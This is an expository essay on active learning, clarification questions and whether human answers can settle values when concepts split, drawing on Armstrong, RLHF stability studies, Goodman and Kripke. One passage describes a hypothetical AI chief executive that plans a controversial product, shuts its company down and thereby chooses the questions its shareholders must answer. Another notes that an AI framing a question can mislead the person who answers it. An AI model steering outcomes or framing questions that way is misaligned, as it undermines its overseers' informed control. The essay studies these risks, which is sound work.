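In *Knows What It Knows*, Li, Littman and Walsh proposed a stricter standard called KWIK. For each input, a KWIK learner must either answer accurately or output "I don't know", after which it can learn from the true answer. If it starts with a finite list of rules that includes the correct one, it can answer whenever the remaining rules agree and abstain otherwise. Each abstention eliminates at least one rule, so a learner with twenty rules makes no mistakes and abstains at most 19 times. *The Extended Littlestone's Dimension for Learning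 with Mistakes and Abstentions* (2016) gives the general limit for a finite list, which is one abstention fewer than the number of rules.

A learner that must be certain before it answers can need a very large number of examples. *The Utility of Abstaining in Binary Classification* (2015) describes a worst case in which the learner must find a single positive input. With ten yes-or-no features, there are 1,024 possible inputs, and the learner may need to see 1,023 of them before it can be sure of the last. A learner that could guess would answer "negative" every time and make only one mistake.

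Taylor, Yudkowsky and colleagues (2016) included a version of this problem, which they called "inductive ambiguity identification", in their AI safety research agenda, *Alignment for Advanced Machine Learning Systems*. The task is to detect when the training data leave a classification highly underdetermined, and to ask the user only then. They wanted guarantees as strong as KWIK's, for example that the system makes no significant mistakes after a certain period.

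Their example is a well-known parable about a network trained to tell Soviet tanks from American ones. All the photographs of Soviet tanks were taken on sunny days and all those of American tanks on cloudy days, so the network learned to detect brightness. A learner that considered only brightness rules might ask about pictures of medium brightness to find out where the cutoff lies, but the answers would refine the wrong concept. A photograph of an American tank on a sunny day would be much more useful, but the learner has a reason to ask about it only if "type of tank" is among its hypotheses.

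### How many answers are enough

One question is enough to choose between two hypotheses if they label the input differently, because the answer contradicts one of them. With more hypotheses, the best yes-or-no question eliminates about half. Four answers can distinguish at most 2⁴ = 16 hypotheses and five can distinguish 32, so twenty hypotheses need at least five questions. Five are enough if each question splits the remaining hypotheses as evenly as possible, leaving at most 10, 5, 3, 2 and then 1. If each question can separate only one hypothesis from the rest, choosing among twenty can take 19 questions.

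By the same arithmetic, the diversify step has to produce a short list. A flexible network could label 100 new images in 2¹⁰⁰ ways, and choosing among all of them takes 100 answers, which means labelling every image by hand.

Random questions are much less efficient when disagreements are rare. The table shows how many random target inputs a person would have to label to find one on which two hypotheses disagree:

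| Disagreement rate | Labels needed on average | Labels needed for a 95% chance |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 2 | 5 |
| 10% | 10 | 29 |
| 1% | 100 | 299 |
| 0.1% | 1,000 | 2,995 |

At any of these rates, the person needs to label only one input if a computer first compares the hypotheses' predictions. The computer must still search as many unlabelled inputs as the table shows, but computer time usually costs far less than a person's time.

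Bobu, Paxton and colleagues (2021) faced this problem in *Learning Perceptual Concepts by Bootstrapping from Human Queries* when teaching a robot spatial concepts such as "above". If a simulator places two objects at random, one is rarely above the other, so a person who labels random scenes sees few positive examples.

#### Allowing for wrong answers

People make mistakes, and a single wrong answer can eliminate the correct hypothesis. Suppose a person errs 10% of the time, independently on each occasion. A majority of three answers is wrong if two or all three of them are wrong, which has a probability of

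3 · 0.1² · 0.9 + 0.1³ = 0.028

or 2.8%. A majority of five answers is wrong about 0.9% of the time. The difference is larger over a series of questions. If choosing among twenty hypotheses takes five questions, the chance of getting them all right is 59% with one answer each, 87% with three and 96% with five. The total number of answers rises from 5 to 15 to 25.

Engineers can also score each hypothesis by how many labels it matches, instead of eliminating it after one mismatch. DivDis does this with 16 labels. If one head is right about all 16 images, the other is wrong about all of them, and 10% of labels are wrong on average, the chance that the two heads tie or the wrong one scores higher is less than 1 in 10,000.

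These figures hold only if the mistakes are independent. If a photograph is too blurred to show whether the animal is a cow, three people may all make the same mistake, and so may one person asked three times. It would then be better to ask about a different photograph on which the hypotheses disagree.

### The disagreement coefficient

With infinitely many rules, counting them doesn't show how many questions are needed. The theory instead measures how quickly the region of uncertainty shrinks as the surviving rules get closer to the correct one. Let *R*(*r*) be the share of inputs on which at least two rules disagree, counting only rules that differ from the correct rule on a share *r* of inputs or less. The disagreement coefficient is the largest value of

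*R*(*r*) / *r*

over all *r* above the error rate ε that engineers are willing to accept.

Suppose the inputs are numbers spread evenly between 0 and 1, and each rule labels every number above some threshold "positive". The rules that differ from the correct rule on at most 1% of inputs have thresholds within 0.01 of the correct threshold. They disagree only within that range, which contains 2% of the inputs, so the coefficient is 2.

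Now suppose there are 1,000 photographs, all of cows. The correct rule labels all of them "cow", and each of 1,000 rival rules labels a different one "camel". Each rival disagrees with the correct rule on only 0.1% of the photographs, but together they disagree with it on every photograph. The coefficient is 1,000, and a person would have to label all 1,000 photographs to eliminate all the rivals.

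The number of labels CAL needs depends on the coefficient. *The Cost of Replicability in Active Learning* (2024) notes that when the coefficient is finite, CAL's dependence on the error rate ε is exponentially better than that of random labelling. In the threshold example, random labelling needs at least on the order of 1/ε labels, or 1,000 for an error rate of 0.1%. Repeatedly asking about the middle of the remaining range takes about ten. CAL can need more than that, because it asks about any input on which the remaining rules disagree, even if only a few unlikely rules differ from the rest. *Activized Learning* (2011) notes that querying by disagreement doesn't save as many labels as possible.

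If a method produces only two rules and one of them is correct, the coefficient is 1 whenever the rules disagree at a rate above ε. The disagreement rate affects how many unlabelled inputs a computer has to search, but not how many labels a person has to give.

#### When a pool of unlabelled inputs is enough

A learner could compose a useful question instead of searching for one, for example by generating a picture of an American tank on a sunny day. Sharma (2026), in *When Can Unlabeled Data Pools Replace Membership Queries?*, studied when searching a pool of unlabelled inputs works as well as composing inputs. In the main analysis, each rule divides the inputs with a flat boundary through a fixed central point, so the label it gives an input depends only on the input's direction from that point.

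Sharma proved that a learner choosing questions from a large enough pool needs almost as few labels as one that composes its own, provided the inputs meet two conditions. No flat surface through the central point may contain a positive share of the inputs, and every range of directions, combined with its opposite, must contain some inputs. If either condition fails, then in some cases the learner with a pool needs on the order of 1/ε labels, even with unlimited unlabelled inputs, while the learner that composes its questions needs on the order of log(1/ε).

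The required pool size depends on the data, so engineers can't set a safe size in advance. In three or more dimensions, for any fixed number of unlabelled inputs, Sharma constructed data that meet both conditions but still require the learner to use on the order of 1/ε labels. The informative inputs are so rare that a pool of the chosen size is unlikely to contain them. The theorems don't account for computing time, and they assume that every answer is correct. They don't cover neural networks, but the same difficulty arises with cows and camels, because if the target photographs don't include a cow on sand, no method of ranking them will produce one.

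### Greedy question choice

A greedy strategy selects whichever question seems most useful now, without planning later ones. *Constraint-Based Analysis of Reasoning Shortcuts in Neurosymbolic Learning* (Takemura, Inoue and Nishino, 2026) analyses such strategies for systems in which a neural network recognises symbols and explicit logical rules constrain what the symbols can mean.

In their example, a network sorts images into four groups, and each group must stand for a different digit from 0 to 3. The rules require only that the first and fourth digits add up to 3, and that the second and third do too. Eight assignments fit: 0123 (the intended one), 0213, 1032, 1302, 2031, 2301, 3120 and 3210. If a person says that the first group is 0, only 0123 and 0213 remain, and asking about the second group shows which is correct. At least two answers are needed, because one answer has only four possible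 values and there are eight candidates.

For *k* wrong assignments and *r* possible labels, Takemura and colleagues proved three limits:

- Any strategy needs at least log(*k* + 1) / log *r* answers in the worst case, rounded up.
- Labelling every group on which the candidates disagree is always enough.
- Always asking about the group with the most different proposed labels takes no more answers than *k* or the number of disputed groups, whichever is smaller. This assumes that the learner has the full list of candidates.

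The limits for the example are two answers at least and four at most.

They have no such proof for asking the question that eliminates the most candidates, and report only that this typically takes on the order of *k* log *k* answers or fewer. Their formula for random questions is also an empirical approximation. With seven wrong assignments, *k* log₂ *k* is about 20, but labelling all four groups would be enough to identify the right assignment. The proved limits are therefore more informative here than the reported pattern.

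Takemura and colleagues also tested a repair procedure on eight benchmark tasks. It finds a wrong assignment that fits the rules, adds the correct label for one item on which that assignment is wrong, and repeats. They proved that it stops after at most *k* steps. One or two labels were enough on the four tasks with handwritten digits, but a driving task needed labels for all 21 of its items.

The procedure failed on two tasks, though adding labels at random solved one of them in 80% of runs. These failures are puzzling because each step settles one more item and neither task has more than 21 items. Across all eight tasks, the greedy and random versions did not differ significantly. The experiments took the labels from a known answer key, so they don't show how human mistakes would affect the strategies.

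### Why one model's uncertainty is a poor guide

Engineers often train a single model and ask people to label the inputs it is least certain about. This can fail badly when the model has learned a misleading cue. A classifier that relies on the background may be 99% certain that a cow on sand is a camel, but undecided about a cow in a muddy field. Engineers would then ask a person about the cow in the muddy field, and the answer would teach the classifier which label goes with mud. If they instead trained two classifiers, one relying on the animal and the other on the background, the two would disagree about the cow on sand, however confident each was.

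Cohn and colleagues saw a similar failure in 1994. They trained a network to recognise points inside either of two triangles, but the initial examples included no points from the right-hand one. The network confidently classified the whole area around that triangle as negative, and it still missed the triangle after ten rounds of questions about uncertain points.

*Active Learning of Robust Models* (Nishikawa-Toomey, Kirsch and colleagues, 2026) illustrates the problem with points on a plane. The vertical coordinate determines the label and the horizontal one usually matches it, so most of the points lie along a diagonal. A classifier trained on these points learns a tilted boundary and is confidently wrong in large areas far from it. The points it is uncertain about lie near the boundary, and it already labels many of them correctly, so asking a human about those does little to correct it.

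Their remedy uses information about where each image came from, such as the camera, country or hospital. It averages the model's uncertainty over the images from each source and requests labels for images from the source with the highest average. The model is more uncertain on average about images that break the misleading correlation, even though it is confidently wrong about some of them.

They tested this on coloured handwritten digits. The pool contained 4,000 images from four sources, and the usual link between colour and label was reversed in one source, which supplied 10% of the images. The table shows the average number of labels needed to reach two levels of worst-group accuracy:

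| Images chosen for labelling | 60% accuracy | 70% accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| From the most uncertain source | 67 | 106 |
| Equal numbers from each source | 257 | 360 |
| The most uncertain individual images | 350 | 736 |
| Random | Not reached | Not reached |

The advantage shrank when each source mixed ordinary and unusual images, and it was small on CelebA, where the misleading cue was harder to learn than the intended one. The results show the weakness of relying on one model's uncertainty about individual images. Nishikawa-Toomey and colleagues did not test heads trained to disagree, so the results do not show whether those heads would be a better remedy than their own method.

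### Language models that ask which meaning is intended

A language model can write out several interpretations of an ambiguous request and ask the user about them. *Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning* (Nguyen-Hien, Teh and colleagues, 2026) presents REVOIR, an assistant that does this. A language model proposes possible intentions and gives each a weight. For each question it could ask, the assistant simulates the user's answers, updates the weights and estimates how much better its next action would be. It asks only if the expected benefit outweighs the burden on the user.

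Suppose the assistant thinks there is a 60% chance that the user wants non-dairy milk in an omelette. The right milk is worth 1 and the wrong milk 0. Using non-dairy milk without asking has an expected value of 0.6, while asking first guarantees a value of 1, not counting the burden of asking. The answer is therefore worth 0.4. If the recipe contains no milk, the answer is worth nothing, even though the assistant is just as uncertain about the user's preference.

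If the weights on the candidate rewards are probabilities, Armstrong's measure of how far a reward has splintered equals the value of an answer that settles which reward is right. In the example with an egg and two bins, that value is 0.5.

Nguyen-Hien and colleagues tested REVOIR on simulated cooking tasks in which each user had hidden preferences. When its prompt included examples of other users' preferences, the assistant satisfied 58.8% of preferences for users like those in the examples and 56.0% for new kinds of user. A model fine-tuned to ask clarifying questions satisfied 44% and asked about five times as many questions. REVOIR also did about 6 percentage points better than an assistant that always asked. Language models played the users, and real people may give vaguer or less consistent answers.

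In a separate test with ambiguous factual questions, Nguyen-Hien and colleagues found that ordinary reasoning models generally asked for less clarification as their reasoning effort increased. The models seemed to spend the extra effort improving their answer to one interpretation of the question.

An assistant can also avoid the extra exchange by listing the interpretations of a request and answering each one in a single response. Saparina and Lapata (2025) trained models to do this in *Reasoning about Intent for Ambiguous Requests*. The approach suits questions with short answers, but an agent that deletes files or cooks a meal usually has to choose one interpretation before it acts.

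A model can offer only the interpretations it has learned. *What Is a Clarification?* (2026) uses the question "Who voiced the snake in the Jungle Book?", which is ambiguous because there is more than one film. A model that has learned about only one of the films can give only one answer, even though the question is still ambiguous.

### What the guarantees assume

The low question counts depend on the correct hypothesis being among the candidates. *Search Improves Label for Active Learning* (2016) points out that a standard analysis of CAL requires the person's answers to be consistent with some rule in the set. Diverse training can miss the intended rule, and the questions may not reveal that it is missing. Suppose the cows in the training photographs stood on grass in dim light and the camels stood on sand in bright light, and the two candidates rely on the background and the brightness.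 If a person labels a photograph of a dimly lit cow on sand as "cow", only the brightness rule survives, and CAL stops asking because no disagreement remains.

Engineers can partly guard against this by having a person label some random inputs at the end. If the surviving rule is wrong on 10% of inputs, a random sample of 29 has a 95% chance of including at least one that it gets wrong. The extra labels cancel much of the saving from choosing questions carefully, and the check is unlikely to catch rare but serious mistakes.

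The learner also needs an input that separates the hypotheses before the choice between them matters. Taylor and colleagues note that work on active learning usually assumes either a very simple set of hypotheses or new inputs drawn independently from a distribution the learner can sample during training. They consider both assumptions far too strong for general use. For example, once an army deploys a tank detector, its opponents may disguise their tanks in ways that no earlier input showed. If the first input that separates the hypotheses appears during a battle, there may be no time to ask a human about it.

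Finally, each input must have a fixed true label that the person can report. Bobu and colleagues explicitly assume that the human teacher already knows the true concept. The calculation for repeated answers also depends on this assumption. If a concept doesn't determine whether an unusual case belongs to it, and 60% of people would say yes, collecting more answers makes a "yes" majority more likely without making it more correct.

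## Whether people have an answer to give when a concept splits

Asking people to choose between hypotheses works best when they already know the answer. In *Beyond the human training distribution*, Armstrong and Gorman tried to construct a case where most people don't know it.

A company trains an AI chief executive on examples of good and bad business decisions and the changes in share price that followed. The AI avoids obviously perverse strategies such as hacking the stock ticker, and has the company make semi-sentient teddy bears, grown partly from cloned human brain tissue, which serve as personal assistants and companions. Everything that happens next is part of the AI's plan. The shareholders receive prototypes at their annual meeting. The public reacts badly, the government bans further production, and the company shuts down for good, leaving the shareholders with the only such teddies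 in existence. The teddies bring them prestige, listen supportively and make them more popular on social media.

### Which concepts stop giving a verdict

One of the two concepts that splinter in this story is benefit to the shareholders. In training, this always meant a higher share price, but now the price is zero and the shareholders have gained something else. Armstrong and Gorman don't consider this a moral surprise, because someone could estimate what the teddies are worth to their owners and compare that with the lost share value.

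The other concept is what it is acceptable to make. The teddies aren't human, and people already have relationships with less sentient beings, such as pets. But the teddies contain human tissue, may have preferences of their own, and serve their owners in a way that resembles servitude to a master. These comparisons lead to different verdicts, and most people's existing values don't determine which should count most.

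Armstrong feels uncomfortable about the brain tissue but could approve or disapprove of the AI's actions, depending on the circumstances. Armstrong would first want to know whether the teddies suffer, what they want and whether they are conscious. The verdict might also depend on which analogy came to mind first, or on how someone heard the story.

Armstrong and Gorman designed the scenario to produce this reaction, and they invite readers with firm views to change the details until they feel unsure too. The scenario therefore shows that such cases can exist, but not how often an AI would meet one. They also argue that people usually extend their values in "non-stupid" ways, and rarely conclude, for example, that hacking the stock ticker is the moral thing to do.

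### Three kinds of question

An AI that wanted guidance about the teddies could ask several questions, and people are not equally well placed to answer them:

| Question | What the person has | What an answer requires |
|---|---|---|
| Should the AI raise the share price by hacking the ticker? | A known answer | Only asking |
| Are the teddies worth more to the shareholders than the shares were? | Values that give a verdict once the facts are known | More facts |
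| Is it acceptable to make a contented servant from human brain tissue? | Values that give no verdict, even with the facts | A decision |

The question about the contented servant is open because the concept behind it is indeterminate. It can be hard to tell such a question from one that more facts would settle. If the teddies turned out to be in constant pain, most people would probably object to them, and the facts would have settled the question. But many people might still be unsure after learning that the teddies were content.

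Even an open question has some answers that nearly everyone would reject. In Filan's interview, Armstrong gave the example of how many human lives the *Mona Lisa* is worth. Armstrong thinks this is undefined for anyone who has not worked it out, and that several answers are possible. But most of the answers people might reach would not lead to a world without art or a world without people.

A society can also avoid some open questions. Armstrong suggested that human rights would be harder to define if many Neanderthals were still alive. People could draw the boundary of "human" widely, or decide not to create beings near it.

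### Answers that people form while answering

People often answer a question even when they have no settled view on it, so an AI may not notice that the question was open. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes two kinds of such answers. Non-attitudes have no opinion behind them, while constructed preferences are formed on the spot from whatever considerations come to mind. Both matter for reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which trains chatbots on people's ratings of the chatbots' answers.

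Ghafouri and colleagues found 44 cases in PRISM, a collection of such ratings, in which the same person rated an identical exchange at least 15 points apart on a 100-point scale. One person scored a chatbot's reply to "Hello" at 10, 50 and 100 on different occasions. Another gave 87 and then 54 to a neutral reply about whether Kanye West is a good role model, perhaps because the reply seemed balanced the first time and evasive the second. The researchers classified 25 of the 44 cases as non-attitudes and 14 as constructed preferences. These figures don't show how common either is, because the researchers selected the cases for their inconsistency and used judgement to classify them.

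A second dataset, PluriHarms, is a better guide to how often people answer inconsistently. In it, 100 people rated how harmful various requests to an AI were, including three pairs of requests that had the same meaning but different wording. A person's two ratings were within 15 points of each other in 70.8% of 281 comparisons, and more than 30 points apart in 16.7%. One person gave 100 to a request for help sabotaging a nuclear reactor and 0 to a reworded version. When the researchers left out the less consistent raters, the majority verdict on whether a request was harmful changed in 18.6% of cases.

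Carelessness could explain some of this, although Ghafouri and colleagues report that inconsistencies persisted among people who passed attention checks. They also accept that a constructed preference can be informative. Someone who chooses the same answer in 75% of contexts has a weak preference, and it can make sense to train an AI on that preference.

Hall, Johansson and Strandberg (2012), in *Lifting the Veil of Morality*, tested whether people would notice if someone reversed their stated moral opinions. They asked 160 people in a Swedish park to rate their agreement with 12 statements on a scale from 1 to 9. Some people rated general principles, and others rated current issues, such as whether governments should be allowed to monitor email to fight crime. A hidden paper slip then reversed the meaning of two statements, so that a person who had opposed the monitoring now appeared to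 support it. The experimenters asked people to read out some of their answers and explain them.

Sixty-nine percent of participants accepted at least one of the two reversals, and 53% argued unequivocally for the opposite of their original view at least once. People with stronger opinions on a statement were more likely to notice the change, but they still missed 31% of the reversals on statements they had rated 1 or 9.

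These people may still have had opinions. Hall and colleagues are reluctant to conclude that half of Swedes have no articulated views on the most visible moral issues of the day. Some trace of the original view may also survive a reversal. In *A massive experiment on choice blindness in political decisions*, Rieznik, Moscovich and colleagues (2017) used a similar method with political statements in Argentina. Participants were less confident about the altered answers even when they hadn't noticed the change. Their voting intentions didn't shift, unlike those of participants in an earlier Swedish experiment. The basic effect is well established. Taya, Gupta and colleagues wrote in *Manipulation Detection and Preference Alterations in a Choice Blindness Paradigm* (2014) that researchers had replicated it in a variety of domains.

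### The effect of order and wording

The case a person considers first can change their verdict on the next one. Troop and Lagnado (2025) studied this in *Case Order Effects in Legal Decision-Making*, which reports five experiments with 1,023 people. In one experiment, 199 people imagined they were judges. A hospital patient wanted to die by suicide on the premises so that doctors could use his organs to save two other people. Suicide is legal in England and Wales but assisting it is not, so the patient and the hospital asked the court for permission. The patient had multiple sclerosis in one version of the case and long-term depression in the other. Everyone judged both versions, in random order.

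| Patient's condition | Granted permission when judging this case first | Granted permission when judging it second |
|---|---|---|
| Multiple sclerosis | 62% | 39% |
| Depression | 21% | 9% |

Most people who saw the multiple sclerosis case first approved it, and most who saw it second refused it. Its average acceptability was 57.9 out of 100 when seen first and 43.4 when seen second, a difference of 0.43 standard deviations. If the two groups were otherwise alike, the order changed the verdict for at least 24 in every 100 people. Order affected the depression case less, and most people refused it either way.

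In another experiment, with about 200 people, judging one case first moved people's second answer away from their first, not towards it. Participants judged shipwrecked sailors who had killed and eaten a crewmate. In one case, the sailors drew lots, and the captain lost and accepted his death. In the other, the captain and the mate killed a sleeping apprentice. Participants rated the reasonableness of the defence in the apprentice case at 51.5 out of 100 if they saw that case first, but at 36.2 if they saw it after the captain case. Most participants (61%) said that the first case had not influenced their answer to the second.

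People may have had a verdict to give despite these results. *Let's not get ahead of ourselves* cites evidence that order effects in similar moral dilemmas arise because people update their beliefs in response to new evidence. For instance, the depression case might have reminded people that some suffering is treatable, and they might have wanted to apply that thought to multiple sclerosis too. People who judged multiple sclerosis first answered without this reminder. However, Troop and Lagnado did not reproduce the order effect when they tried to draw people's attention to the relevant considerations directly. An experiment that let everyone revise both answers at the end would help to distinguish incomplete thinking from the lack of a verdict.

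Wording can also have a large effect on people's answers. In a well-known problem about a deadly disease, people choose between a programme with a guaranteed outcome and a gamble. Researchers describe the results as either lives saved or lives lost. *Tapped out or barely tapped?* (2019) repeated this with experienced and inexperienced online participants, and the odds ratios for the effect of wording were 4.09 and 4.66. An odds ratio of 4 would turn an even split into 80% against 20%.

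### Stable answers and lasting disagreement

Many moral judgements hardly change when people are asked again. Boerstler, Keswani and colleagues (2024), in *On The Stability of Moral Preferences*, asked people which of two patients should receive the only available kidney. In the larger of their two studies, 82 people took part in up to ten sessions over two weeks. Six pairs of patients appeared twice in every session, with the patients' positions and the order of their details varied. People made the same choice at least 99% of the time on average for the three pairs chosen to be uncontroversial, and 86% to 88% of the time for the three controversial pairs.

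In one controversial pair, the first patient would gain 10 years of life, had waited five years and had an elderly dependant. The second would gain 20 years, had waited three years and would be able to work longer hours. The first patient received 53% of the choices, but the average participant gave the same answer 86% of the time. Random choices would have given about 60%, because the figure counts whichever patient a person chose more often. Most of the split therefore came from disagreement between people whose own views were fairly stable, at least over two weeks.

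A group can thus be divided even when each person in it has an answer. Its members may also be answering different questions. Ghafouri and colleagues point out that "helpful" can mean informative to one rater, emotionally supportive to another and actionable to a third. Each rater could be consistent, so repeating the question would not reveal the difference. In Armstrong's terms, the concept has already splintered, with different people keeping different parts of it.

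A larger study of kidney decisions, *Moral Change or Noise?* (Keswani, Cousins and colleagues, 2025), found similar stability among 404 people who completed three to five sessions. People changed their answer about 6% to 20% of the time, depending on the pair of patients, and did so more often when the pair involved more trade-offs.

Some people seemed to settle on a simpler rule. Among those whose repeated answers were most stable, later choices depended more heavily on a few features of the patients. Experience may have helped them work out what they cared about, or they may have been tired and stopped reading all the details. Keswani and colleagues note that an AI should follow the later answers if the first explanation is right, but arguably not if the second is.

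Reflection plausibly makes answers more consistent, but these experiments didn't compare people who had deliberated with people who hadn't. Slower answers were slightly less stable, but that could be because hard decisions take longer. The philosophers Kumar and Campbell propose that people revise their moral beliefs when they notice that they have treated similar cases differently. *Let's not get ahead of ourselves* objects that none of the order-effect studies they cite tested this.

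The evidence suggests that people have definite answers to many moral questions and lean towards an answer on many others. But none of these experiments used a case as strange as the teddies. People's answers became less stable as the trade-offs got harder, even when the considerations were familiar, so their answers about new kinds of being are probably no more stable.

### Why behaviour does not separate values from errors

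Even a perfectly stable answer needs interpretation. Suppose a shareholder votes against making more teddies at every meeting. At least three explanations fit:

| What the shareholder wants | How the shareholder chooses | Vote |
|---|---|---|
| No more teddies | Picks the option that best serves this goal | Against |
| More teddies | Picks the option that worst serves this goal | Against |
| Nothing in particular | Votes against out of habit | Against |

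The last two sound absurd, but Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, showed that behaviour cannot rule them out. They describe a person using a reward function *R*, which represents what the person values, and a planner *p*, which turns those values into behaviour. The planner includes all the person's biases and mistakes. If π is the person's behaviour in every possible situation, an explanation fits when

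*p*(*R*) = π

Their first theorem is that for any behaviour π and any reward *R*, some planner makes the equation true. The proof is that the planner can ignore *R* and always produce π. Anything a person does is therefore compatible with any values. Watching the person for longer doesn't help, since the theorem already assumes that the AI knows what the person would do in every situation.

The obvious reply is to prefer the simplest explanation. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that describes the planner and the reward. They then show that some useless explanations are about as simple as any explanation can be:

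1. Take the simplest explanation that fits. A short program can compute the person's behaviour from it by applying the planner to the reward.
2. Another short program can turn that behaviour into a new explanation, in which the person values doing exactly what they do and always succeeds.
3. The new explanation is therefore at most slightly longer than the simplest one.

The same argument applies to the explanation that the person values nothing and only follows habits. Reversing the signs of both the planner and the reward also takes only a short program, so for every sensible account of someone's values, an account with the opposite values is almost equally simple. These results depend on the conversions being short in the chosen programming language, as they are in ordinary languages.

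Armstrong and Mindermann also argue, without proving it, that the explanation people would accept is considerably more complex than the useless ones. It has to describe human biases in detail, including why an irrelevant number affects what people will pay for chocolate more than what they will pay for wine. If they are right, a preference for simplicity favours the wrong explanations. This limits Armstrong's later appeal to "natural" rewards, because simplicity can exclude an odd rule for sorting rubes and bleggs but can't show whether a person's choices express values or mistakes.

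### The assumptions that would separate them

Armstrong and Mindermann call what is missing normative assumptions. These are assumptions about what people are likely to value, or what counts as roughly rational behaviour, and observation alone can't supply them. People judge each other's motives and mistakes all the time and often agree, so they must already share many of these assumptions.

Machine learning researchers commonly assume that people usually choose what they value most and make random errors. This rules out the shareholder who always picks the worst option, but it handles systematic biases badly because it treats a repeated mistake as a preference. One could also assume that what people say about their values is evidence of them. In Filan's interview, Armstrong accepted that observations alone can't reveal values, but argued that they can become evidence once we make assumptions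 about how people's statements relate to their values.

How a person reaches a decision could also help. Armstrong and Mindermann imagine that Alice is playing poker against Bob. She has a full house, which loses only if Bob holds the two remaining tens, but Bob is playing very confidently. Alice calls, and two opposite goals could explain why. She may want to win money and have worked out from the cards that she probably will. Or she may be attracted to Bob, want him to win, and have judged from his confidence that he will.

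If someone could inspect the procedure in Alice's head, they might see whether it estimated her chances from the cards or from Bob's behaviour, and so discover which goal she had. But they would need to know which parts of the procedure represented the cards and which represented Bob, and that is hard to establish in a human brain.

The experiments on moral judgement depend on normative assumptions too. Treating the order effect in the multiple sclerosis case as an error means assuming that people's values don't depend on which case they read first. Almost everyone would accept that, but deciding which of the two rulings was the mistake requires a further assumption, and people are less likely to agree on it.

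Keswani and colleagues had the same difficulty. They could see that people's choices had changed, but not whether this was because of a change of mind, fatigue or chance. They recommend asking people for reasons as well as choices. Reasons may help, but they also need interpretation, since many of Hall and colleagues' participants gave coherent reasons for opinions they had never expressed.

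## Whether asking a human only moves the arbitrary choice

Most people's existing values don't settle whether it is acceptable to make a contented servant from human brain tissue. If an AI asks a shareholder anyway, it will probably get an answer. A sceptic could object that the choice is then no less arbitrary than if the AI had made it alone:

1. If the old concept doesn't settle a new case, the person's answer is a new decision, not a report of what they already meant.
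2. Someone has already chosen the candidates, the wording of the question and the person to ask. Other choices could have led to another answer.
3. The answer covers one case. The AI has to extend it to further cases, and the answer doesn't determine how.
4. A choice that nothing determined in advance is arbitrary.
5. Therefore, asking a person doesn't remove the arbitrary choice. It moves the choice to the person, to whoever set up the question, and to whatever extends the answer.

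The first premise is false when the concept is hidden, as when a doctor says whether a patient has a collapsed lung. But someone still has to set up the question about the lung, and an AI still has to extend the doctor's answer to other patients.

### What someone decides before the person answers

The candidate rules depend on both human judgment and the network. In Filan's interview, Armstrong said that HappyFaces has two answers only because people judge the expression and the word to be the features that matter. The network limits the candidates further because it learns some rules more easily than others.

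Designers can also build in values without noticing. Armstrong's example is a program that treats list articles as more likely to be clickbait. Clickbait attracts people's attention in a way that isn't good for them, so the programmer who adds this rule is judging what is good for readers, even though the rule looks technical.

The wording of the question can matter as much as the candidates it offers. According to an old story, Plato defined a human as a featherless biped, and Diogenes held up a plucked chicken in response. Armstrong retold this to a Claude model without mentioning a chicken. In his version, a man grabs "one of his fellows" by the neck and argues that the fellow isn't human because he is small, pale and a bit stupid. Claude concluded that the fellow was human. Each of those details is true of a plucked chicken, but together they suggest a person. Someone who answers an AI's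 question about the teddies could be misled in the same way, because the AI writes the description.

An AI can't avoid this by reporting everything. In *Value generalisation theory of change*, Armstrong points out that a list of the future positions of atoms would be accurate but meaningless to us. The AI has to summarise, so it must decide what is important enough to include. For example, it must decide whether to mention the suffering of insects and, if it has concluded that insects don't feel pain, whether to leave them out or explain its reasoning.

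It is also hard to say when an answer is free from pressure. An AI that points a gun at someone is coercing them. But we would want an AI to tell a parent that their child is about to die and there is no time to explain, if that were true and the AI hadn't caused the emergency or let it develop. Armstrong concludes that "uncoerced feedback from a reliably informed human" is meaningful but has no formal definition that works in every future. Some ways of getting such feedback are still clearly better than others.

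In the story of the AI chief executive, the AI even chose which question people would face. Nobody had to judge the teddies until the AI had them made. If it had developed a different product, the shareholders' concept of an acceptable servant might have stayed unsettled without harm.

### How an answer extends to the next case

Suppose a person labels a photograph of a cow on sand "cow". This eliminates the background rule, but the animal rule and the rule "go by the animal until 2030 and by the background afterwards" both fit every label so far.

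The philosopher Nelson Goodman explained why such rules are hard to exclude in *Fact, Fiction, and Forecast* (1955). Suppose an object is "grue" if it is examined before 2030 and is green, or is not examined before 2030 and is blue. Every emerald examined so far is both green and grue, so these emeralds seem to support the claim that all emeralds are grue as much as the claim that all emeralds are green. But if all emeralds are grue, an emerald first examined in 2031 will be blue.

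"Grue" looks less natural than "green" because its definition mentions a date. Goodman replied that this depends on which words we start with. Someone who grew up with "grue" and its counterpart "bleen", which swaps the two colours, would need a date to define "green". Goodman's solution was to favour "green" because it is better entrenched, meaning that people have long used it to make predictions and have no such record with "grue". Entrenchment is a fact about human practice that can't be discovered by examining the emeralds.

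Armstrong told Filan that an AI should ignore "grue and bleen" cases unless there is some sign that a value will flip. One of Armstrong's arguments was that odd extensions tend to cancel out. If one extension gives human life no value from tomorrow and another gives it twice its present value, their average is the present value. But the result depends on which extensions are paired. "Half as much" and "twice as much" also look like a natural pair, and they average 1.25 times the present value. Armstrong's appeal to how other human values behave is stronger. Like Goodman's solution, it relies on what people have done so far.

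Saul Kripke applied the problem to what people mean by their own words in *Wittgenstein on Rules and Private Language* (1982). Suppose someone has never added a number as large as 57. Kripke defines an operation called "quus", which gives the ordinary sum when both numbers are below 57 and gives 5 otherwise. The person is asked for 68 + 57 and answers 125. A sceptic says the person always meant quus by "plus", so the answer should be 5.

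The person's past sums fit both operations. They may remember learning to count two heaps together, but the sceptic can ask what they meant by "count" for heaps of this size. Knowing what they would have answered doesn't help either. People make mistakes, and a list of everything someone would say doesn't separate the mistakes from the rule. (Armstrong and Mindermann's theorem raises a similar difficulty about values.)

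On Kripke's reading, which some scholars dispute, Wittgenstein accepted that no fact about a person alone settles which rule they mean. We say that someone means addition when their answers agree well enough with other people's, and we correct them when they don't. If this view is roughly right, interpretation ends in shared habits, because any further rule would need interpreting too.

The third premise is therefore true, but it applies to arithmetic as well as teddies, and few people would conclude that teaching a child to add merely moves an arbitrary choice. Teaching works because the child tends to continue the examples as the teacher would, so the practical question is whether an AI does the same.

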